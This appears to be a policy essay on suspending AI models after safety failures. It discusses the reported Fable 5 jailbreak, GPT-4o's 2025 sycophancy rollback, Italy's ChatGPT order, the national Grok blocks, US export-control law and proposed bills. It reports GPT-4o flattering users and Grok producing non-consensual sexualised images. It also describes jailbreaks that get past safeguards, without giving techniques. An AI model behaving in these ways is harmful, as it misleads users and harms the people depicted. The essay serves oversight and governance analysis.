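Small developers would find any schedule harder to meet. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on its safeguards, which a company of 30 people can't do. Open-source projects have the same problem, and in June the Linux Foundation and about 20 founding members launched Akrites, a shared security response team for critical projects, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Small AI developers could also share a team, or get extensions like the 14 days that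 Anthropic may grant a maintainer who is making progress. Extra time should apply only to the complete fix, because attackers can do as much harm with a small company's model as with an equally capable one from a large company, and even a small host can close an account or switch off a feature within hours.

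## When suspending a model is justified

If a developer can't lower the risk from a flaw in time, it can take the model offline, or a government can require it to. A suspension takes a released model or feature out of use with the intention of restoring it. News reports often call this a ban or a shutdown, but they also use those words for measures that disrupt users much less or much more.

### Suspension and similar measures

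| Measure | What users lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | The whole model, for a time | Fable 5 in June 2026 |
| Permanent withdrawal | The whole model, for good | A model that its developer has given up on repairing |
| Rollback | The newest version, but they get the previous one back | An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 |
| Disabling a feature | One ability | A chatbot that can no longer edit photographs |
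| Vetted access | The model, unless they are on an approved list | Mythos 5 after 26 June 2026 |
| National block | The service, if they are in a particular country | Grok in Indonesia in January 2026 |

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) also includes limits on how often people can use a model. In one of its scenarios, networks of AI agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country and stealing trade secrets. The developer reduces the number of requests each user can make per hour, except for approved customers with safety-critical work, such as emergency services. This suits harm that depends on a large number of requests, but would do little against an attacker who needs only one working exploit.

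Limiting a model to vetted users is least disruptive before its general release, because nobody has to give up a tool they already use. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, as Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

Suspensions of any kind are uncommon. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of them nobody had stopped the system. Stopping it may not have been justified in every case, since a shutdown can't undo the damage from a single bad answer.

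### The argument for suspending during repairs

The case for taking a model offline while its developer works on a flaw has four premises:

1. The flaw adds serious risk to what attackers can already do.
2. Some of the harm could be irreversible.
3. Lesser measures will not hold.
4. The developer can probably fix the flaw.

If all four premises are true, users lose a service for a few weeks but avoid irreversible damage. The argument doesn't depend on proof that anyone has misused the flaw. But people can reasonably dispute each premise, and in June 2026 they disputed all four.

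Whether a suspension is justified depends partly on how much risk the model adds beyond that of other available models. The security technologist Bruce Schneier considers Fable 5 one more incremental improvement in AI. In a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), he assumes that rival frontier models are at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year behind. If he is right, a suspension can only delay attackers' access to these capabilities. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a pause of two or three weeks to restore the safeguards. A delay can also help if defenders use it to patch their systems.

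Irreversible harm is a reason to suspend a model. A company can't make stolen medical records private again, and an attacker who has used a jailbroken model to build a hacking tool keeps the tool after the jailbreak stops working. But a suspension can cause irreversible harm too. If a defender would have used Mythos 5 to find a hole in a hospital's network on 15 June, and a criminal finds it by other means on 20 June, the suspension has contributed to the break-in. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director quoted by thezvi, said the restriction would further shorten the time companies have to prepare for AI-driven attacks.

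More than 100 security specialists made a similar case in an open letter to the administration. According to SC Media, they argued that defenders need AI to fix old and new code faster than adversaries can attack it, and that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The second argument weakens the first, because if GPT-5.5 can do the same work, defenders lose little when Fable 5 goes offline, even though attackers also gain little from it. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, complained that the letter contradicted itself and pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway.

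The loss was probably most serious for the roughly 200 members of Project Glasswing, some of whom were due to get Mythos 5. thezvi argues that even a real jailbreak of Fable 5 would not have justified taking Mythos 5 away from them. That seems right if the jailbreak was the only concern, since a vetted organisation with access to Mythos 5 does not need to jailbreak Fable 5.

Anthropic had options besides the two in Sacks's account of the calls, which were fixing the bypass and withdrawing the model. For example, it could have sent all the public's coding requests to Opus 4.8 for a weekend and kept Fable 5 available for everything else. This would have annoyed programmers, but much less than losing the whole model would have annoyed everyone. It might have failed if people could disguise coding requests as something else, but testers could have checked that in a few hours.

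Monitoring, another measure short of suspension, can stop someone who needs many sessions to plan an attack, but not someone who gets a complete exploit in the first answer.

Anthropic found a fix whose side effects it considered acceptable, although Moussouris had doubted that a good one was possible. The lack of an acceptable fix wouldn't have been a reason to leave the model up. Officials would then have had to decide whether to withdraw it permanently, and they should want much stronger evidence for that than for a pause.

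### Whether this standard would stop all releases

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objects that this standard would stop all new releases, on the premise that every safeguard the industry uses is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks.

Anthropic's reasoning is valid, but it assumes a rule that officials may not have intended. The administration official who spoke to Axios was concerned with models at least as capable as Mythos. Under a rule limited to those models, a narrow jailbreak of a weaker model would have no consequences. The rule would still become very restrictive as other developers caught up, which Schneier estimates would happen within months. Anthropic was therefore wrong about the rule's immediate effect on weaker models but mostly right about its eventual effect.

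The argument with four premises avoids this problem because a jailbreak alone doesn't satisfy all four. Someone also has to show that the jailbreak adds serious risk and that a measure short of suspension would fail. Most narrow jailbreaks would meet neither condition.

### Whether Anthropic should have paused Fable 5 itself

thezvi thinks the jailbreak claim was nonsense but that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down anyway when officials asked, and argued afterwards. Partly this is a point about dealing with powerful people. But thezvi also thinks companies should establish a habit of complying first, because a future request may be a good one and there may be no time to debate it. The exception would be a request that officials clearly knew to be baseless, where a company that complied might never get its model back.

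One objection is that a company that suspends a model whenever officials call and ask gives them the power to remove any product without stating a reason. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that companies that pull a model as a precaution may fall behind competitors that don't. Anthropic had reason to worry that officials who disliked the company would find new grounds to object when it tried to restore the model.

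A short pause with a fixed end would have addressed most of these objections. Anthropic could have announced that Fable 5 would go offline for 48 hours while it tested Amazon's technique, and would return unless the tests or the government produced evidence of something worse. It could also have kept Mythos 5 running for its partners and let its foreign employees keep working on the problem, both of which the export order prohibited without a licence.

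On balance, Anthropic should have paused the model. The best reason was that nobody yet knew how far the technique reached, not that officials had asked. The model had been public for only three days, so few customers had built anything that depended on it. A source told Axios that a pause would have satisfied the government. If that was right, Anthropic would have lost a weekend instead of nearly three weeks. But the source may have been wrong, and the government could still have imposed the order on Monday.

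### Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of stopping

Let *h* be the extra harm expected from each day that a flawed model stays available, with whatever lesser measures are already in place. Let *c* be the loss from each day that it is offline, and *T* the number of days the repair takes. If both accrue evenly, leaving the model up costs *hT* and suspending it costs *cT*. Suspension is better when

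*hT* > *cT*, that is, when *h* > *c*.

Repair time cancels out when weighing the harm a suspension would prevent against the losses it would cause, because both grow with the length of the suspension. The prospect of a quick repair is therefore a weak argument for suspending a model, and a long repair doesn't by itself show that the losses would be too great.

If a shutdown costs users $5 million a day and an attack would do $1 billion of damage, suspension is worthwhile when the flaw raises the daily chance of such an attack by more than 0.5 percentage points. These figures are invented, and no good public estimates of either cost exist for Fable 5. Both estimates should account for substitutes, since *h* is lower if attackers can switch to another model and *c* is lower if users can.

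Officials rarely know *h* when they have to decide. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technique unlocks capabilities that would cause $100 million of expected harm a day, and a 90% chance that it does nothing important. Then *h* is $10 million a day, twice the $5 million daily cost of the shutdown, so a pause makes sense. If a day of testing reduces the 10% to 2%, *h* falls to $2 million and the model should be restored, even though nobody has fixed anything. With these figures, a pause is justified only when the probability is above 5%.

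There are three common situations in which the repair time matters after all.

#### An abrupt shutdown has fixed costs

When a model is suspended, customers whose software stops working have to find a replacement, even if the suspension lasts only two days. They may also change their plans permanently. According to thezvi, Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter, told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States. They may keep those contracts after the model returns.

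If *F* is the fixed cost, suspension is better when *hT* > *F* + *cT*. When *h* is greater than *c*, this means

*T* > *F* / (*h* − *c*).

With *h* at $10 million a day, *c* at $5 million a day and *F* at $20 million, a shutdown is justified only if the repair takes more than four days. When stopping is itself expensive, engineers' ability to fix a flaw within a day may be a reason to leave the model running, even though people usually find short suspensions the easiest to accept.

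Developers can reduce the fixed cost of a suspension, *F*, in advance. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing the possibility of restrictions into contracts and agreeing on fallback systems with customers. They also note that dangers may appear long after release, when many other products may depend on the model. *F* is therefore likely to be lower for a model released three days ago than for one released a year ago.

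#### The technique spreads

If more attackers learn a jailbreak each day, *h* rises. Suppose it starts at $2.5 million a day, half the cost of a shutdown, and doubles every week. The total harm after *T* days is about

$25.2 million × (2^(*T*/7) − 1).

Ignoring fixed costs, the choices compare as follows:

| Repair time | Leave the model up | Suspend at once | Leave it up for a week, then suspend |
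|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $43 million | $50 million | $40 million |
| 20 days | $158 million | $100 million | $90 million |

In both cases, total losses are lowest if the developer waits until day seven to suspend the model, when the daily harm equals the daily loss from the shutdown. But waiting works only if the developer can see the technique spreading. A post on a popular forum could increase the number of attackers from one to thousands overnight, so a developer that plans to wait should be ready to switch the model off at any time.

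#### The harm is irreversible

Some disasters are too severe to accept in exchange for a useful product, even if its expected benefits outweigh the expected harm. Officials might therefore cap the total risk they will tolerate. If the chance of disaster is 0.1% each day, the total risk is about 0.3% over three days and 3% over thirty. A government with a 1% cap could leave the model available during a repair that takes about ten days, but not during a longer one.

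Some harms cannot be undone, which also favours suspending a model when the facts are unclear. An official who suspends a model by mistake can restore it the next day, although the fixed costs of the suspension remain.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that by Sunday, early use and user feedback had led the company to conclude that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

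The risk was hard to measure but could have been serious. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them may have acted on bad advice about their health or relationships. Reversing the update caused very little disruption, since users got back a version they had been happy with a week earlier. With *c* close to zero, even a modest *h* was enough to justify the reversal. OpenAI also didn't need to fix the update quickly, because it could have kept the old version running indefinitely.

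A rollback is better than a suspension whenever an earlier version of the model lacks the flaw. Anthropic couldn't roll back Fable 5 because it had no earlier version on general release, but customers could still use Opus 4.8. For many of them, the June suspension was closer to a rollback than to a loss of service. A rollback is less useful against a jailbreak if the older version has weaker safeguards, unless that version is also not capable enough to do much harm.

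OpenAI's mistake was releasing the model even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good.

### Italy's order on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered a temporary limit on ChatGPT's data processing in Italy (Liguori and Foco, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, 2023). The authority objected to how OpenAI collected and used personal data and to the lack of age checks, rather than to a jailbreak. ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy but kept running elsewhere.

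Less than two weeks later, on 12 April, the authority published its terms. Garante privacy's notice, *ChatGPT*, required OpenAI to explain on its website how it processed data, let people object to the use of their data, provide ways to correct or erase false information about them, and ask users to confirm that they were adults, all by the end of the month. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT was back on 28 April, two days before the deadline.

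OpenAI could restore the service before meeting all of the authority's requirements. It had until 15 May to run a public information campaign, until 31 May to submit a plan for an age verification system and until 30 September to put the system in place. The authority also continued its investigation.

This was a good way to end a suspension, but the suspension itself may not have been necessary. Taking ChatGPT offline couldn't remove anyone's data from a model that OpenAI had already trained. The authority could have set the same deadlines while the service kept running, and it eventually did so for age verification. Its best reason for acting at once was that children were using the service without any age check, and more were joining every day.

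In 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and a court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy* explains that the court didn't decide most of the privacy questions and held that the case should have passed to the Irish authority once OpenAI's Irish company became its recognised base in the EU. The ruling is therefore not evidence either way on whether the 2023 suspension was justified.

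### The national blocks on Grok

In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did so on 11 January, and the Philippines also blocked it. People had already been harmed when these countries acted, and nobody can reliably recall a picture once it has spread online.

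The case for blocking all of Grok depends on whether a smaller measure would have worked. X, Musk's social network, which offers Grok, first limited public image generation to paying customers. It later stopped users from generating or editing pictures of people in revealing clothing, according to Mint's *Grok deepfake controversy*. If X had switched off image editing on the first day, most people who used Grok to answer questions would hardly have noticed. But a government can't switch off one feature of a foreign company's product, so blocking the service was a reasonable way to pressure X to act.

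The way these suspensions ended is harder to defend, because both governments relied on company assurances. On 15 January, Malaysian authorities said X had to demonstrate that the misuse would no longer occur, as Anews' *Malaysia lifts restrictions on Grok AI after compliance pledge by X* (2026) reports. They lifted the block on 23 January. The communications minister said X had confirmed that users could no longer make such images, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia lifts ban on Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*. The Philippines' cybercrime centre said the developer had promised that the platform would stop using any form of content manipulation, as Sowa reports in *Kolejny kraj wycofuje się z zakazu dla Groka*.

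Nine Reuters journalists tested these assurances by uploading photographs of themselves and asking Grok to undress them or put them in provocative poses. Between 14 and 16 January, it complied with 45 of 55 requests, dev.ua reports, including 17 where the reporter had said that the images would be used to humiliate someone. In early February, Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) found that the chatbot still made such images after being told that the people shown did not consent. X had announced curbs only on Grok's public posts, while the reporters used the chatbot directly, so X may have kept its promise. The tests also don't establish what users in Malaysia could do, though a regulator could have found out in an afternoon with a few volunteers.

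Indonesia was more careful when it restored access to Grok on 1 February. X had made written commitments, but Indonesia called these a basis for evaluation and said it would keep testing the measures. It also warned that it could suspend Grok again, according to Business Today's *Indonesia restores access to Elon Musk’s Grok under ‘conditional’ approval* (2026). Testing the measures before restoring access would have been better still.

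The dispute continued after the blocks ended. On 23 November, two US state attorneys general sued Musk's companies, arguing that they had avoided safeguards when they designed and launched the chatbot, according to The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). If that is true, the companies had to build a safeguard that should have existed from the start, rather than repair a broken one.

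### A universal jailbreak in active use

None of these cases involved a severe jailbreak that criminals were already using. For example, someone could post a universal jailbreak of a hosted model with Mythos-level hacking skills, and within hours attackers could be using it to break into hospitals.

The added risk is serious, some of the harm is irreversible and the technique is spreading. The developer should first try to block the posted prompt, which might take an hour. If the block holds, suspension is unnecessary. If attackers get past it with small changes to the prompt, the developer should suspend public access to the model that day, without waiting for a perfect measurement of severity.

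Even then it shouldn't switch the model off for everyone. Vetted defenders would need it more than ever, and the developer could watch their accounts closely. The engineers and outside testers working on the repair would need it too. The June order was badly designed because it shut out Anthropic's foreign employees and UK AISI, one of the main testers of Anthropic's safeguards. thezvi reports that Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption and that a US official called the idea "completely illogical". An exemption for UK AISI's testers would have been easy to defend and might have sped up the repair, though a general one for British customers might have been hard to justify.

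A jailbreak that works on one model might also work on its rivals. If equally capable rivals stay online, suspending one model would mostly move attackers to the others, so the developers would have to act together to stop the attacks.

### An open-weight model

O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models whose developers control access, because nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Suspending an open-weight model after a million downloads would hardly reduce the harm from attackers, but law-abiding companies might stop using it on their lawyers' advice. The public would then lose many of the model's legitimate uses and gain very little protection.

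Two partial measures may still be worthwhile. Cloud companies that run the model for customers can suspend their own versions, which would stop attackers who lack the hardware to run a large model themselves. If someone discovers the danger within an hour or two of release, removing the model's files could keep the number of copies small, though anyone who has a copy can upload it again. After that, money and effort are better spent on protecting the likely targets.

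### How a suspension should end

The rules for stopping AI systems include very little about restarting them. Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven included binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explained when it could resume. Perez reasonably describes Fable 5's return as staged and conditioned on evidence, but Anthropic and the government had to work out the conditions as they went along.

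An order to suspend a model should include the conditions for lifting it, or they should follow within days, as they did in Italy. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the day after the June order, Sacks wrote that the administration wanted to remove the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". His post on X named a condition, but an adviser's post doesn't bind the Commerce Department, and "patched" could mean blocking one jailbreak prompt or all of them.

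The conditions for lifting a suspension should also match the reason for it. If officials were worried only about a jailbreak, a tested repair should be enough. If they were also worried about access from China, they needed to say so, because a classifier for coding requests would not have resolved that concern.

If governments refused to lift a suspension until a model was jailbreak-proof, every suspension would be permanent. In practice they tend to accept less, and the outcome then depends more on negotiation than on evidence. Malaysia asked for a demonstration that misuse would no longer occur, but accepted the company's assurance. US officials had reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, but accepted a classifier aimed at one jailbreak technique. They might have reached a better-tested result sooner if they had initially asked for something Anthropic could deliver,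 such as a set number of hours of expert testing that found no comparable bypass.

A developer can restore a model in stages while testing continues. It can give vetted users access first, as with Mythos 5. For a model like Fable 5, restoring the unaffected abilities first would often make more sense. Most people who used it for writing or research did not make "fix this code" requests, and they could have regained access while the new classifier was still being trained. At each stage, the developer can watch for attacks on the repaired safeguards before giving more people access.

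Every suspension also needs a review date. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", so the restriction would continue if the government did nothing. It would be better for a suspension to lapse after a week or two unless officials renew it and explain what they have learned since the last decision. They might extend the suspension if the technique turns out to be worse than they thought. But if they find that the chance of serious harm has fallen from 10% to 2%, they should restore the model while the developer finishes the repair.

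## Who may order a suspension, and by what procedure

The United States has no law written for taking a dangerous AI model offline. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took one offline using export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries. Lawyers disagree about whether this was lawful, and a lawsuit that might have settled the question ended without a ruling.

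### The legal grounds for the June order

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally puts a type of item on a public list, which applies the same rule to every exporter, but it can also send an is-informed letter to impose the requirement on one company privately and with immediate effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing broader rules.

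The letter to Anthropic was secret at first, so early commentators had to guess its legal basis. Just Security pointed to the department's power over exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the export regulations a plausible basis but couldn't tell how much the order covered. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and it turned out that Lutnick had relied on neither chemical nor nuclear weapons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the two provisions he cited:

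- section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
- section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Reuters, working from its own copy of the letter, described the same grounds in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026). An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the emerging-technology power before.

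### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, they get text back, but the model stays on its server. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on which item is controlled. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest thing to classify as technology. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents.

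Outputs are a less obvious fit. In the regulations, technology includes information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. A working exploit written by Fable 5 might therefore count, and the user certainly receives it. But Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and mentioned no particular outputs. Mayer Brown notes that he also didn't identify any controlled item that the models are needed for. And this theory doesn't cover a foreign customer who wants help with a job application. To ban all foreign use on this ground, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block dangerous answers, which the two sides were already disputing.

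The department seems to have treated access itself as an export. When Lutnick let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for "deemed exports" to their foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the passage. Those employees would only be using the model, so Anthropic would have needed a licence only if use counts as an export.

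BIS had long taken the opposite view of online software. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown says are still on the bureau's website, it held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider doesn't hand over technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to a technology isn't a release of it. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests many legislators thought BIS lacked the power to control it. The bill is weaker evidence of that than the opinions, since legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power an agency already claims.

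Harvard Law Review expects the department to respond by raising distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic could hardly deny this danger, since it has complained that foreign labs such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. The article replies with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a machine turns into object code that people can barely read. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Because distillation takes so many questions, it could justify a cap on how many one customer can ask, but it is a poor reason to ban all use.

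Anthropic could also claim an exemption for software that is already widely available, but this fits awkwardly with its main argument, that customers receive only a service and never the model. If that is so, Anthropic hasn't really published the model.

The critics have the better argument about customers. Their argument is weaker for foreign employees who handle the weights, because giving someone the weights probably is a release.

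### Whether the power was meant for this

Even if access is an export, the military-intelligence rule is an odd basis for a worldwide order, because it concerns particular countries and Lutnick applied it to every foreign person everywhere. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented. The department could fairly reply that a control limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account with a hosted model from anywhere. But the order in theory left Americans free to use Fable 5, so the officer could evade the worldwide control too, by getting an American to open the account.

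One US official later told Axios that Lutnick's goal was to get the models offline. If so, the power was even less suited to the purpose, because it doesn't apply to Americans. It worked as a shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't separate its American users from the rest.

The emerging-technology power has its own procedure. The bipartisan letter of 18 June contained twelve questions for Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Its four signatories asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, as they read the Act, must come before anyone identifies an emerging technology for control, and, if not, what allowed it to skip that step. They also asked when the department first told Anthropic about its concern, whether the company got a chance to fix the problem, who could restore access and by what criteria, and whether other developers would get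 similar letters.

Kessler testified in July that "is informed" letters need no interagency review. He may well be right about the military-intelligence rule, but the department may still have had to follow the notice process to use its emerging-technology power. If so, the whole order depended on the military-intelligence rule, which covers only a handful of countries.

Kessler also said, according to S&P Global, that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they don't follow the voluntary early-access arrangement in President Trump's executive order of 2 June. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, but the threat of an export ban makes the arrangement much less voluntary in practice. At the same hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained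 that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies.

The department had other options, each with a drawback. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control on them, using a holding category in the regulations. Every developer would then know what was controlled, but writing such a rule takes longer than sending a letter. The Treasury's sanctions powers already cover some cloud services for Russia, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

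### Free speech and retaliation

EFF, a digital rights group, also objected to the order on constitutional grounds. In the 1990s it challenged US export controls on encryption software, and courts accepted that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects computer code. EFF sees the same danger to free speech in restricting AI models, especially when officials act alone and without clear standards.

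The encryption cases help less than EFF suggests, because they concerned people who wanted to publish code, and Anthropic does not publish Fable 5's code or weights. An argument based on users' interest in reading the text they receive would be better, though even that protection has limits. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, reads the debates that followed the same lawsuits as settling that the government can control intangible code. EFF and Hoefer can both be right if officials may restrict code but have to justify doing so. A ban on writing exploits for foreign users would be easier to justify than one that also stopped Canadians from asking about tax law.

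EFF also raises the possibility of retaliation, an argument that doesn't depend on whether a model is speech. The government can't use an otherwise lawful power to punish a company for its public positions. In the dispute over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, a court issued a preliminary injunction that kept the sanctions from taking effect. To challenge the June order as retaliation, Anthropic would need evidence of a retaliatory motive. Officials' angry remarks about the company would be some evidence, but Amazon's warning gave them a separate reason to act.

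Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises its claim that the order went beyond the export control statute. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company, confirms that it dropped the case once access returned. A suspension that lasts a few weeks will usually end before a judge can rule, so officials could use the same power repeatedly without a court deciding whether they have it.

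### The case for acting first

Not all export lawyers object to the order. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive because export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and a model that can both defend and attack networks is the kind of dual-use product they are meant to control. On this view, if officials conclude that a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Hoefer similarly argues that nobody can "un-export" a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model adds something new may act too late.

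This is a good argument for a fast order, but a much weaker one for an order with no procedure for settling the merits afterwards. Anthropic and the government had to improvise that procedure. Hoefer observes that CAISI can already do the testing, but that there is no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. Without one, officials will probably drift towards restricting any model that has a sensitive ability, because showing that a model can write exploits is far easier than showing that it writes better ones than an adversary can already get.

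### The European power

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand measures against a risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern that the model poses a systemic risk in the EU. The Commission's AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. If the provider offers good enough commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

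The Act as adopted makes these powers enforceable from 2 August 2026, so the Commission couldn't have used Article 93 against Fable 5 in June. Any use of it since would be very recent. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer gets more protection here than Anthropic got from the Commerce Department. The Act applies the EU's market surveillance rules to these models, so the Commission must state its grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to be heard. In urgent cases it can act first and hear the provider afterwards. The procedure's weakness is speed, because an evaluation and a dialogue could take months, and attackers can use a jailbreak in the meantime. The Commission can take a model off the European market but can't make an American company restore one, so Article 93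 also doesn't help Europeans who lose a model because of an order from Washington, as they did in June.

### Bills in Congress and the September accord

The fullest American proposal is the bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model, released or not, that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the thresholds are almost the same as in the California and New York laws (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage), but the risk has to be present or impending. A model could qualify by giving help with a cyberweapon that isn't otherwise publicly available.

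The bill's procedure has these steps:

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Provisional order | Needs only a preliminary judgement; the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close; lapses after 45 days at most |
| Hearing | The developer applies within 10 days; the Secretary decides within 30 days of the application and has to show adequate evidence |
| Final order | Needs a written finding with facts and reasons; lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding |
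| Request to lift the order | The Secretary answers within 14 days |
| Court review | Begins after a final order, except for constitutional claims |

An order could apply only to certain users, uses or routes of access, so the Secretary could block coding requests from the public while vetted defenders kept their access. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and, where a repair could remove the danger, describe that repair, neither of which the June letter to Anthropic did.

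Judicial review comes too late, though. A developer that applies for a hearing on day 10 may wait until day 40 for a decision, and the provisional order can run until day 45. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered that entire suspension, and no judge could have reviewed it on ordinary grounds. The hearing is also held before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks.

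A bigger gap is that the bill appears to cover only restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. On that ground, any federal official, including the President, must use this procedure to restrict a frontier model. A future Secretary could instead cite diversion to foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did, and argue that the hearing, the written reasons and the deadline don't apply. A weaker justification would then need less procedure than a stronger one. The drafters could close the gap by covering every federal order that withdraws a released model for safety or security reasons.

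Amazon's finding probably would not have met the threshold. Some minor bugs and one exploit demonstration are far less serious than a billion-dollar attack, and Anthropic could have argued that GPT-5.5 offered the same help. But a provisional order requires only a preliminary judgement, and officials might have made that judgement if they feared that the technique gave users access to Mythos-level hacking capabilities.

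These provisions may change. Trahan released a revised outline on 19 November that would keep stronger state laws in force, but had not released the bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer ones. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

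Approval before release wouldn't settle what should happen when someone finds a jailbreak three days later. Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards despite long testing before launch. The regulator would need a way to suspend its approval, which would raise all the same questions about notice and evidence. Evaluators inside the company could be more useful at that point, because they could try a reported technique on the real model within hours and give officials better evidence than a phone call.

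Two other bills show how easily a law on suspensions can fail to cover the cases it is meant for. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers a system only if an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Fable 5 was three days old, so it would have been exempt unless the department counted all of Anthropic's models as one system. The bill also covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and Amazon's researchers found the bypass by testing.

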